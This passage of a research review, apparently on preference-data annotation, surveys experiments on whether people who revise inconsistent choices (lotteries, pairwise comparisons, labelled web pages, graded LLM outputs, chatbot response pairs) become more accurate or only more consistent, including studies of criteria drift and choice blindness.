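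Most of these experiments use lotteries, which are lists of money prizes with a stated chance of winning each, and their results apply only partly to text. A lottery takes up a few lines, so participants can take in three conflicting choices at once, whereas annotators whose choices among three long chatbot answers form a cycle have to reread all three. Participants also know everything relevant about a lottery from the start, so looking again can only catch carelessness, while rereading text might also reveal a false claim that the annotator missed. Participants choose for themselves, but annotators often apply somebody else's instructions, so a label that an annotator wants to keep may still be noise. The percentages below are therefore poor predictions of how often annotators would revise. The methods carry over better, especially the checks on whether people revise only because somebody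 seems to expect it.

### Choosing a rule, then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, so any later conflict would be between two of a person's own decisions. The 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered six rules. One was transitivity, which means that if you choose A over B and B over C, you also choose A over C. Another, which the researchers call consistency, was to make the same choice whenever the same options come up again. Repeat agreement measures this behaviour.

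Each rule appeared as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries, with a description underneath. After at least 30 seconds, the subject decided whether to have the rule applied for her or to make the choice herself. Her decision could affect her pay, because the researchers paid her for one decision drawn at random from the whole session. If they drew transitivity and she had selected it, she would choose between lotteries A and B, and between B and C. If she preferred A to B and B to C, she would receive the outcome of A without choosing between A and C. If she had not selected the rule, she would also choose between A and C herself. Selecting a rule therefore makes sense only if she is happy to follow it with lotteries she has not yet seen, or wants to avoid the effort of deciding.

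People might also select rules to please the experimenter or to avoid deciding. To check this, the researchers added a control rule with the opposite conclusion for each of the six rules. Under control transitivity, for example, anyone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A. Of the subjects, 83% selected transitivity and 11% selected its control. The averages across all six pairs were close to these figures.

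Subjects then made 33 lottery choices, picked because people in earlier studies often broke the rules on them. Wanting to follow a rule made no detectable difference to whether subjects followed it. They broke the rules they had selected 30% of the time and those they had not selected 24% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. Of those who selected transitivity, 43% broke it at least once, and of those who selected consistency, 46% broke that rule at least once.

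Finally, subjects saw each conflict on one screen, with the selected rule beside the choices that broke it and a neutral note that the rule would have led to a different choice. Subjects could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Both the original and revised decisions stayed in the draw for payment. The table shows what subjects did with each conflict. "Other changes" covers people who changed both the rule and their choices, or whose new choices still broke the rule.

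| Rule | Conflicts | Kept the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 8% |
| All six control rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Control transitivity | 22 | 23% | 50% | 0% | 27% |

The transitivity results are clearer than the overall ones. In 27 of the 41 conflicts with transitivity, subjects revised their choices to fit the rule, and in only two did they give up the rule. Nobody revised their choices to fit control transitivity, and in half of those conflicts the subject dropped the rule. If subjects had simply obeyed whatever rule was on the screen, the figures for the two rules would have been similar. With only 41 conflicts, though, the true share of revisions could plausibly be anywhere from about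 50% to 80%.

The results for other rules are less reassuring. One control rule required people to choose a plainly worse lottery, and subjects changed their choices to comply in 7 of 16 conflicts with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 participants and a more complicated rule called independence. It says that mixing the same third lottery into both options should not reverse a preference. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 31% of conflicts with it, and to fit its opposite at the same rate. The researchers suggest that online answers are noisier and that the rule is hard to understand. Many annotators are also paid online workers, so a project that explains a complicated rule to them and counts the changes may be measuring compliance.

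Some conflicts, however, may remain because people get tired and stop paying attention. Subjects kept 31% of conflicts at the first opportunity to revise for a given rule and 40% at the last, though this difference could be chance. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, people selected more rules and so had more conflicts to consider, and the share they kept rose from 33% to 65%.

Close calls may also account for some of the revisions. One online participant said the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose" and switched them all to what the rule required. People who find two lotteries almost equally good lose little by switching, and a rule gives them a way to decide. Online participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence. Those who scored above average did each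 about equally often. The researchers treat this as a correlation with several possible explanations, but it fits poorly with the idea that careful thought always leads people back to the rule.

### Breaking a contradiction into small steps

People can hardly decide whether they meant to break a rule they don't understand, so Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, split independence into six simpler rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement and to choose between safer and riskier incomes. The students' payment didn't depend on their answers.

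Under one of the six rules, a gamble in two stages is worth the same as a single gamble with the same final chances. In a simplified example, a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance of a high income is a 25% chance of that income. Students compared the investments once in stages and once with the stages combined. If they chose the safer investment in one version and the riskier in the other, they saw both choices on one screen. They then said whether it made sense to choose the same in both versions or differently, and they could change one choice, both or neither. If their choices formed an intransitive cycle, they could rank the options or decline to. The experiment used only chances of 50% and 25%, and the students had some training in probability beforehand.

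The most complete results cover 237 students who returned two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. Contradictions between versions fell from 22.4% of the possible number in their original choices to 8.4% at the end of the second session, and intransitivities fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The researchers found no sign that consistency rose and then fell back within a session.

Intransitivity fell partly because of how the question was asked. Any student who agreed to rank the options removed the cycle, even if she was unsure of the order. The final figures were also taken after the second round of revision, so they do not measure how consistent the students would have been if nobody had pointed out their contradictions again.

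Students kept breaking one rule about as often as before through both sessions. Under this rule, outcomes that can no longer happen should not affect a choice among those that still can. The screens and experimenters were the same as for the other rules, so a general urge to agree with whatever the screens implied would probably have reduced these contradictions too.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated the students' willingness to take risks. They assumed that each student had a fixed attitude to risk, described by a standard formula, and that her choices departed from it by random error. The variance of this error fell by 70% between the first choices and the last. The average attitude to risk showed no systematic change, although the estimate was imprecise.

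This result is weak evidence that revision removes noise without changing the underlying preference. If each student had resolved her contradictions by tossing a coin, her choices would also have become more consistent, and the estimated error would have fallen. The average attitude to risk might not have changed either, because some students would have settled on the safer option and others on the riskier one. We could distinguish the two explanations only if we knew whether each student's revised choices were closer to her own considered view.

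### Standing by a contradiction

People are less willing to revise their contradictory choices when they hear reasons on both sides. The classic example of such choices comes from a pair of problems devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. In the first, you choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second.

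These choices break the sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. In each problem, both options have the same payoff with 89% probability, and the problems differ only in whether that payoff is $1 million or nothing. The statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed the principle, reversed his own choice after working this out and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". Someone who disagrees can reply that giving up certainty is a real loss, and that she would never forgive herself for ending up with nothing when she could have had a million.

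In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave subjects written arguments for and against the choices they had made in problems of this kind. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that few subjects revised their choices, even after the violation was explicitly explained to them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the study had only 29 subjects and used no real money. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse have since repeated it with more people and real payments. In an earlier version of their paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) report that the original pattern held up, with choices systematically breaking the principle after people had read the arguments but not before. Many participants regarded their choices as reasonable in the circumstances.

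This is bad news for the simple view that people break such rules only because nobody has explained them. It says less about transitivity, which is a different rule and may be more appealing. But people can have reasons for cycles as well. In one problem that Herweg and colleagues used, a single random draw decides what all three lotteries pay:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
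| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates to miss out on money may choose gamble Y over gamble X, because X could leave her with €5 when Y would have paid €14. She may choose Z over Y, because Y could leave her with €3 when Z would have paid €9. She may also choose X over Z, because Z could leave her with €9 when X would have paid €24. Her choices form a cycle, though she has a reason for each one. In a 1991 experiment that used half these amounts, in pounds, 21% of 100 subjects made this same cycle of choices.

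Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design made rules look too attractive. A sensible rule may seem better next to an absurd control rule, and nothing in the original design suggested why anyone might want to break it. They therefore left out the control rules and called each remaining rule a "choice assistant". Most of their lottery displays made it easy to compare what the options would pay in the same event. For each rule, subjects reviewed all their relevant choices together, including those that already followed it.

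The 237 subjects in the main experiment were less keen on the rules from the start, with only 68% selecting transitivity and 54% selecting consistency. The researchers classed a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up selecting the rule and changed her choices to follow it, and as intentional if she ended up not selecting the rule and still broke it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. For transitivity the figure was 73%, and it was 83% in an additional group of 112 subjects who saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format.

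Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which participants they include. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it. Humphrey and Kruse objected that this excludes the people most likely to reject the rule. When Herweg and colleagues also excluded them, the share of transitivity violations that were intentional fell to 43%. That is still far from Nielsen and Rehbeck's result, where participants changed 27 choices and dropped two rules, so the wording, the choice of lotteries and the grouping of revisions probably matter as well.

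But the label "intentional" is too strong for many of these cases. The reported percentages imply about 167 intentional violations across the study's four rules. In about 118 of them, the subject had declined the rule at the beginning and never changed her mind. Declining a rule doesn't mean rejecting it, though. Nielsen and Rehbeck observe that a person who agrees with a rule and trusts herself to follow it has little reason to select it. Inattentive subjects are also misclassified, because a violation is classed as a mistake only if the subject takes action. A subject who declined transitivity, chose in a cycle and then clicked through the revision screens without reading them would count as an intentional violator. Counting only revisions can also mislead, because a subject may revise out of compliance rather than regret.

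Herweg and colleagues report that 52% of the subjects they could classify broke at least one rule and that all their violations were intentional. But they could classify fewer than half of the 237 subjects. Of all subjects, about 23% fell into this group, 11% made only mistakes and 11% never broke a rule. The other 55% showed mixed or ambiguous behaviour, which suggests that many annotators may be hard to sort into the careless and the principled.

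### More consistent comparisons, no better fit

Even if people accept a correction, the corrected answers may not describe their preferences any better. Linares Llamas (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, found that removing intransitivities from graduate students' answers did not make the answers represent their preferences better. The students used the analytic hierarchy process, in which a person says how many times better one option is than another, and a program turns the answers into numerical weights. According to Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, 18 students compared cars, an algorithm removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking, and most students said in a questionnaire that the new ranking did not represent their preferences better.

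The experiment had only 18 students, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The algorithm also changed answers without asking the students what they had meant, so it could remove a cycle by reversing a judgement that the student was sure of. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014) report in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction* that Linares himself thought it would be interesting to repeat the experiment with people making the corrections.

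Ishizaka and Antoniades, in *Are inconsistent decision better?*, report such a test with 62 participants. One task was to compare five ways of travelling to an airport, and the other was to estimate the relative distances of five cities from Portsmouth. A program checked the answers for inconsistencies of size as well as direction. For example, someone who says that A is twice as good as B and B three times as good as C should also say that A is six times as good as C. The program pointed out the comparison that fitted worst with the others and let the participant change it. If the participant declined, the program moved on to the next. This continued until the answers were consistent enough or no comparisons were left.

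Consistency improved in all 39 travel cases and all 34 distance cases in the analysis. The participants then saw three rankings, based on their original answers, their own revisions and an automatic correction, without knowing which was which. For travel, 12 said the original ranking represented them best, 13 chose the revised one and 14 the automatic one, about the split expected from random choice. For distance, the figures were 12, 18 and 4. More participants chose the revised ranking than the original, but the difference could be due to chance.

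Unlike lottery preferences, the distances have correct answers. The original ranking was closest to the truth for 18 of 31 participants, the automatic one for 7 and the revised one for 6. But the original and revised answers had similar average errors. If the five true distances are scaled to add up to 1, the average error per city was about 0.047 for the original answers, 0.045 for the revised ones and 0.070 for the automatic correction. People's own revisions made their answers more consistent but not clearly more or less accurate, while the automatic correction reduced accuracy.

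One reason for the small effect may be that the ranking combines all ten comparisons among five options, so correcting one bad answer changes it little. A corrected label could matter more in a preference dataset where each response appears only once, though such a dataset has no cycles to expose the error.

People also contradict themselves far more on some subjects than on others. In *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues asked 227 students to compare the sizes of countries on an invented map and to compare summer houses by how much they liked them. On an index where random answers average 100%, inconsistency was around 1% for the map and 9–13% for the houses. Some of this gap may come from differences in the size of the ratios, but it is plausible that people are less consistent when comparing houses. The students could see the countries' sizes on the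 map, but they had to decide for themselves how much a better view makes up for a smaller kitchen. An annotator weighing warmth against accuracy has to make a similar judgement.

### What a revision reveals about the original choice

Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation of a rule that a person would not maintain once she understood the rule and its implications for her choices. They argue that the revised choice deserves more weight because she makes it with strictly more information. She sees her earlier answers side by side, along with the rule that connects them. But she can tell from the revision screen that someone has noticed the conflict, and she may respond to that too.

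Each check in these experiments addresses a different explanation. In Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, about half of the pairs students were asked to reconsider already followed the rule. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for contradictory pairs, so they weren't changing answers merely because they could. Control transitivity makes blind obedience an unlikely explanation for Nielsen and Rehbeck's transitivity results. Letting people drop the rule or keep their conflicting choices removes some of the pressure to change a choice.

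None of this rules out a wish to appear consistent. Someone who wants to look sensible will leave matching answers alone because they contain no conflict, reject a rule that calls for cycles, and repair a cycle in her own choices when shown it. Someone sincerely correcting her mistakes would do the same. People can be truly embarrassed by their inconsistency, as with the participants in Tversky's 1969 experiment who denied that their choices had been intransitive.

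Some studies avoid much of this pressure by letting people revise their choices without mentioning a rule. Herweg and colleagues report that, overall, choices in these studies also move closer to expected utility theory, the standard theory that requires transitivity and independence. This suggests that some of the original contradictions were slips or came from too little thought. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that these studies give less clear evidence that people prefer their later answers, since nobody has shown them the rule at issue.

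Even a sincere revision can change a label that was right. In the earlier worked example, where each label had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a cyclic triad contained 1.2 wrong labels on average, and reversing one at random raised that to 1.4. Each reversal either removes an error or adds one, so an annotator who resolves her cycles by reversing one label becomes more accurate only if she picks a wrong label more than half the time. If she does so 70% of the time, the average falls to 0.8. Similarly, if she gave two different answers to the same pair and changes one to match the other, both may end up wrong.

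A developer can learn more by asking annotators what they noticed. An answer like "I overlooked that C never answers the question" identifies an error that someone else can check, whereas "I should be consistent" doesn't show which label was wrong. Their explanations may still be unreliable, since some people fail to notice when an experimenter has secretly swapped their choice. A better test would give annotators new comparisons some weeks later, without mentioning the earlier contradictions. If seeing and revising their cycles improved their judgement, they should make fewer errors than similar annotators who did neither, measured against an answer key where one exists. If they only produce fewer cycles, they have learned to be consistent but may not judge any better.

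## Experiments in which labellers revise earlier labels

People who revise their choices between lotteries usually become more consistent, but that does not show that annotators who revise preference labels become more accurate. A randomised trial could test whether they do. Annotators would label pairs of model responses, some with a known correct answer, and the researchers would randomly assign each annotator to one of two groups. One group would review its labels while the other spent the same time labelling new pairs, so that extra practice couldn't explain a difference. Some weeks later, both groups would judge the original pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers would count how many of the stored labels were correct and how often the later answers matched them.

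Searches for a trial of this kind found none.

Such a trial would not need to be very large. For a rough estimate, suppose 20% of labels are wrong without review and 10% with it, and the later answers are wrong 20% of the time in both groups. If all errors are independent, the later answers would match 68% of unreviewed labels and 74% of reviewed ones. Repeat agreement would rise by 6 points while accuracy rose by 10, because the later answers also contain errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 200 labels per group if they measured accuracy, but about 900 if they measured repeat agreement. The real numbers would be higher, since labels from the same annotator are not fully independent.

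In the closest existing experiments, people sorted web pages, trained an image search or graded single outputs. In the most detailed study of how annotators read while they choose between responses, the annotators were not asked to revise any labels.

### Sorting the same web pages four weeks apart

A labeller's idea of a category can change as she works, which can make her labels inconsistent. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. For example, someone sorting web pages into "about travel" and "not about travel" may have no opinion on an airline's page for investors until she comes across one, and her decision may then conflict with how she sorted earlier pages.

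To find out how common this is, the researchers had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. The experts' labels were 81.7% consistent on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points between experts, according to *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk by one of the researchers. For six of the nine, a test of symmetry showed a significant change in their labels.

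The symmetry test is more informative than the average consistency of 81.7%. If every changed label came from an independent slip, that average would imply an error rate of about 10%, but such slips should move about as many pages into the category as out of it. An expert with average consistency changed about 37 labels. If the labels were a simple yes or no, the change would be significant under the usual version of the test only if at least 25 of the 37 went the same way. The six experts' changes were therefore lopsided. This could happen if an expert started to accept pages she used to reject, or if she grew tired and rejected anything doubtful. In both cases, combining her answers from the two sessions would mix two standards rather than average out random errors.

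The researchers' solution, structured labelling, lets people sort items into groups within each category. Amershi illustrates it with a labeller deciding whether pictures show a cat. She puts clear cases into "definitely cat" or "definitely not cat". When a picture shows a lion or a poster of a cat, she can start a group for it and name the group, which helps her remember what she decided. Later she can move, merge or split the groups. An assisted version also recommends a group for each new item and shows her similar items.

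Kulesza and colleagues tested the tool in experiments that included a controlled laboratory study, and found that people labelled more consistently with it than with ordinary labelling. According to Amershi, participants also revised significantly more labels with the tool and preferred it.

The extra revisions may not have caused the increase in consistency. The tool also gave people named groups, and the assisted version suggested where items belonged, so either feature could have helped even if nobody had changed a label. Grouping can also raise consistency without any new judgement of the individual items. If a labeller puts twelve lions in one group and moves the group to "not cat", all twelve get the same label, whether or not it is correct.

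The task was also classification rather than preference. Each web page either belongs to a category or doesn't, and the labeller's main difficulty is deciding where the boundary lies. An annotator comparing two responses has to weigh their strengths, which may deserve different weights for different prompts. A developer could still adapt the tool by letting annotators group pairs that pose a similar dilemma, such as an accurate but cold reply against a warm but vague one, and check whether they had decided those pairs in the same way. Annotators would have to be free to treat some of the pairs differently, because warmth may matter more to a worried patient than to someone asking for a train time.

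### Taking labels back while training an image search

In an earlier Microsoft study, *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) compared people who could undo their labels when training a machine-learning system with people who could not. They found that people readily revised their work, and that this improved the resulting models for difficult concepts.

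*Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (2011), a later summary by the same researchers, describes the experiment in more detail. Participants used CueFlik, a program that re-ranks the results of a web image search. A user with a concept in mind, such as "pictures with quiet scenery", marks some images as examples of it and others as counterexamples. The program learns which visual features, such as colour, edges and texture, best separate the two sets, and ranks the remaining images by how well they match. The user looks at the new ranking and decides what to mark next.

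In a previous experiment with CueFlik, the models had often got worse as people added examples, and participants had no easy way to undo this. The 2010 version let participants remove single examples, undo and redo their actions, or return to an earlier model. They used these options in 68% of the tasks where they were available, and one said that working without revision "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". Participants produced better final models with revision than without it, in the same amount of time.

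Some participants also saw a history of their recent models, with a graph of each model's estimated reliability. The history made them spend more time and perform more actions, but their models were no better. One participant admitted, "I wanted the graph to go up instead of concentrating on [the results]."

The way the program calculated reliability helps to explain this. The program left out each labelled example in turn and checked whether the model could predict its label from the others. The graph therefore showed how consistent a person's labels were with each other, not how well they matched the concept she had in mind. She could raise her score by adding easy examples or removing awkward ones. A project that showed annotators their repeat agreement or number of cycles might encourage the same behaviour.

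Participants in this experiment also saw how their labels affected the model, and they could remove a correct example because the model had learned the wrong thing from it. Amershi and colleagues encourage this, suggesting that people should consider how different labels would affect the system in relation to their goals, as well as which class an object belongs to. That makes sense for someone building her own image search, but an annotator who chose labels in a preference dataset for their effect on a reward model would no longer be recording which response she preferred.

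The study shows that revision can improve a model without taking extra time, at least when people can see the model's mistakes straight away. However, the final models were somewhat worse than the best ones participants had reached along the way, so people who could go back did not always know when to do it.

### Graders who discover their standards while grading

Concept evolution also occurs when people judge the output of language models. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading.

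The researchers observed nine practitioners who had built products with language models. The participants spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen, a program that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. It suggests criteria, has the user grade some outputs as good or bad, and keeps the checks that best match those grades. The outputs came from GPT-3.5, which had to pick out up to three well-known people, places or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them in a sentence. The researchers asked participants to think aloud and then looked for common themes in the transcripts.

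Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any output in which one of the entities was not a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another participant had a rule against hashtags but reconsidered it when the model turned "#Nike" into "Nike", saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

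Early grades may therefore follow a standard that the grader has since abandoned. Several participants realised that they needed to change earlier grades and were glad that the program let them. Another twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with previous grades, without believing that the output was bad. Grading this way would raise the grader's measured consistency while adding labels that the grader did not believe in.

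If standards change mostly at the beginning, it makes sense to review the first labels before the rest. Suppose an annotator's standard settles after the first 300 of 1,000 labels, the settled standard would reverse one in ten of those 300, and there are no other errors. Reviewing the first 300 labels would uncover all 30 outdated ones, but reviewing 300 at random would uncover only about 9. Having annotators practise on pairs that don't enter the dataset could prevent some outdated labels. One participant thought the program should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

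But Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because the criteria depend on which outputs people happen to see. They compare graders to teachers who change their marking scheme as they find new mistakes in students' work. Their sessions were too short to test whether criteria eventually settle.

It is also unclear whether the later standard is better. Participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. Shankar and colleagues did not measure how many grades participants changed, or whether the changes brought grades closer to any outside standard. Their nine volunteers had answered a call for people interested in the problem, and they graded single outputs rather than choosing between two.

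Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found more evidence of criteria drift with a different task and different people. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each participant read a prompt, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers and could refine their criteria or add new ones. After seeing the answers, experts wrote criteria to address errors in them, while lay users wrote criteria to address gaps.

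Experts often wrote detailed criteria before seeing any answer. One dietitian, for example, wanted breakfast cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit of added sugar. This suggests that people with professional training may have more of their standards settled before they start labelling, though the study did not examine anyone's labels. It also cannot show how often people change their criteria unprompted, because the researchers asked participants to refine or add criteria after reading the answers. Some of the additions may have come from another 15 minutes of thought. A comparison group that spent the extra time without seeing any answers would have separated the effect of reading answers from the effect of more time.

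### Re-reading responses before choosing

Annotators can also re-read the text before they give a label. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read while comparing responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They recruited 300 people online to judge ten pairs each, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. All the text was blurred until annotators moved the mouse over it. The researchers counted the prompt or a response as re-read if an annotator left it and later came back for at least a second.

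Annotators re-read something in 54% of comparisons. They returned to the response they went on to choose in 38% of comparisons and to the one they rejected in 25%. The last thing they re-read was usually the response they chose, which De Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check before submitting. If so, many annotators were confirming a decision rather than testing it, since looking for faults in the chosen response would also require comparing it with the other one.

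Agreement between annotators was fairly low. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.25. If annotators chose each side about equally often, two annotators of the same pair agreed a little over 60% of the time. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often. Those who disagreed more often looped, which means going back and forth between the two responses, and took slightly more time per word.

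Annotators decided for themselves when to re-read, so the result doesn't show that re-reading improves labels or that developers should ask for more of it. Differences between annotators or between pairs could also explain it. Conscientious people may both re-read more and judge more accurately, even if the second reading adds nothing. An annotator who sees early on that one response is better may glance back at it to make sure, and other annotators will probably agree with her because the choice is easy. On a close call, she may switch between the responses several times and still disagree with others. In that case, the difficulty of the pair causes both the looping and the disagreement. The researchers found that annotators did not re-read more when the responses were similar in meaning, but this doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause, because two responses with very different content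 can be equally good.

The two results also overlap, because an annotator cannot go back and forth between two responses without re-reading at least one of them. The same behaviour counts towards both a measure linked with agreement and one linked with disagreement. Both links are weak. If each test used about 3,000 observations, the reported statistics correspond to correlations of about 0.06. A developer who used loops to decide which labels to review would find few of the unreliable ones.

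Even a strong link with agreement between annotators would not show that the labels were more accurate, because a shared bias towards longer responses could also raise agreement. To test the effect of re-reading, researchers could have annotators read both responses twice for a random half of the pairs, then compare the labels with an answer key.

The study also found that annotators often decided before reaching the end of a response, which is a better reason for review. They rarely skipped words near the beginning but skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. An annotator who stops halfway may miss a correction or a false claim in the final paragraph. A review that makes her read the endings could give her new information, but just asking her to choose again might not. However, annotators in the study who read less of the text did not disagree with each other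 more often, so the skipped parts may seldom have mattered.

### Endorsing an old statement and repeating an old choice

People can also review their earlier statements about what they want from a model, instead of individual labels. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to participants in PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues checked for inconsistent scores. In November 2023, each participant had written a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. About 22 months later, 530 of the original 1,500 participants returned, and the researchers showed them their old statements and asked whether these still reflected their preferences.

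Of the 530 participants, 92% agreed or strongly agreed with their statements. This is striking because the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. Participants could also edit their statements, and 47% did. The average edit added, deleted or replaced 121 characters. Kirk and colleagues call this small, but it is about the length of a sentence, and the original statements had only two to five. Many participants therefore agreed with their statement as a whole but still changed part of it. The only theme that became clearly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

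The 92% doesn't measure repeat agreement, because participants saw their old statements and didn't have to produce the same answer again. Agreeing also took less effort than objecting. Many such statements would be hard for anyone to reject. If someone had written that a model should be honest, clear and polite, most other participants would probably have agreed too. Showing some participants a stranger's statement would have revealed how much of the 92% was specific to their own views. The people who came back may also have had more stable opinions than those who did not.

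A general statement also leaves most individual choices open. Someone who wants accurate and concise answers will still endorse that wish two years later, but it doesn't settle which response she should choose when one is more accurate and the other more concise. She could choose differently each time and still agree with the statement.

The same participants were much less consistent about particular conversations. In each part of the experiment, they talked to four models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and, in the same session, ranked the models by preference. The model with the highest rating was also ranked first only 69% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The 69% is not comparable with the repeat agreement over three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants compared only two responses and answered in the same format both times.

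The experiment also gives some indication of how well general descriptions predict particular choices. One group of participants talked to a model whose instructions included a profile of them, which GPT-4o had written from their demographic details, their 2023 statement and their past conversations and ratings. They rated these conversations 59 points on average. A model fine-tuned on participants' individual ratings from 2023 averaged 65, about 6 points more than the generic model. The profile therefore seems to have improved little or not at all on the generic model, while the old ratings were useful despite their noise. But most of the advantage may have come from learning what people like in general, because a model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together did almost as well. The models with personal instructions also wrote shorter answers, which participants tended to like less, so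 the comparison does not isolate the effect of the statements.

To find out whether old labels still hold, a developer has to have labellers judge the same items again. In *PRISM-X*, participants judged new conversations. If they had also re-rated some of the replies they rated in 2023, with the old scores hidden, the study could have measured repeat agreement over 22 months.

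## How a second look can mislead

A second answer is useful only if it comes from a fresh judgement of the two responses. An annotator who sees her earlier label may repeat it without judging again, and one with a fixed bias will repeat her mistake even if she doesn't see the label. Developers can also raise agreement by how they choose which answers to keep or how they word the question.

### Explaining choices they never made

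Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when a response they rejected is presented as their choice. Fifty participants from Prolific, an online research platform, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and the participant had to explain why. On four of these ten pages, Wu showed the response the participant had rejected. The pages did not show the other response or any A or B label.

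Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that connected the name with Venus. The next page showed her the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and she praised it as "specific and accurate".

She was not typical. In 42 of the 182 unreported cases (23%), the participant's written explanation drew on the swapped response, as hers did. In 69 (38%), it matched the response the participant had originally chosen, for example by praising details about Columbus that only that response contained. These participants still knew what they had liked, and some may not have read the new page. The other 71 explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either response. AI models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking, so the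 exact shares are uncertain.

The 91% may not hold for other annotators or other pairs. Only 11 of the 50 participants reported any swaps, so a few people paying closer attention could have changed the result noticeably. Participants agreed with the stored HH-RLHF labels on just 56% of pairs, which suggests many of them had weak preferences or paid little attention. Wu acknowledges that professional labelling platforms often keep both responses on the screen and that most don't collect written reasons.

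Wu changed what participants saw after choosing and didn't ask them to judge the same pairs again, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are unreliable either. But the result matters for open review, in which the annotator sees her earlier label. If she once pressed the wrong button, the review screen will present the response she meant to reject as her choice, just as Wu's page did. Wu's participants let most swaps pass moments after choosing, so open review may miss even these slips, which should be easy to catch. Showing both responses and asking for a new choice should work better than showing the stored choice and asking her to confirm it.

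### The original experiments with faces

Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the original experiment, in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately. Even when they had unlimited time and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27%. Their explanations for swapped faces were as confident and detailed as those for faces they had actually chosen.

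Wu's 9% is close to this 13%, but the tasks differ so much that this may be a coincidence. A participant who watches a card slide across a table has little reason to doubt it is the one she pointed at. Wu's participants saw no such trick, but they had to remember the content of two texts rather than two faces.

Participants may also notice a swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, swapped colour photographs on a computer screen and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Once told about the swaps, they identified 83% of those they hadn't reported and rarely picked out unaltered trials by mistake. Their pupils had also widened on the unreported swaps. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key, the computer had failed, or the false results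 were part of the experiment.

The evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them was weaker in a second experiment, which used black-and-white faces. Its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. In both experiments, people reported more swaps when they had been more confident in their choice. Annotators may therefore be least likely to challenge a wrong label when the options are hard to choose between.

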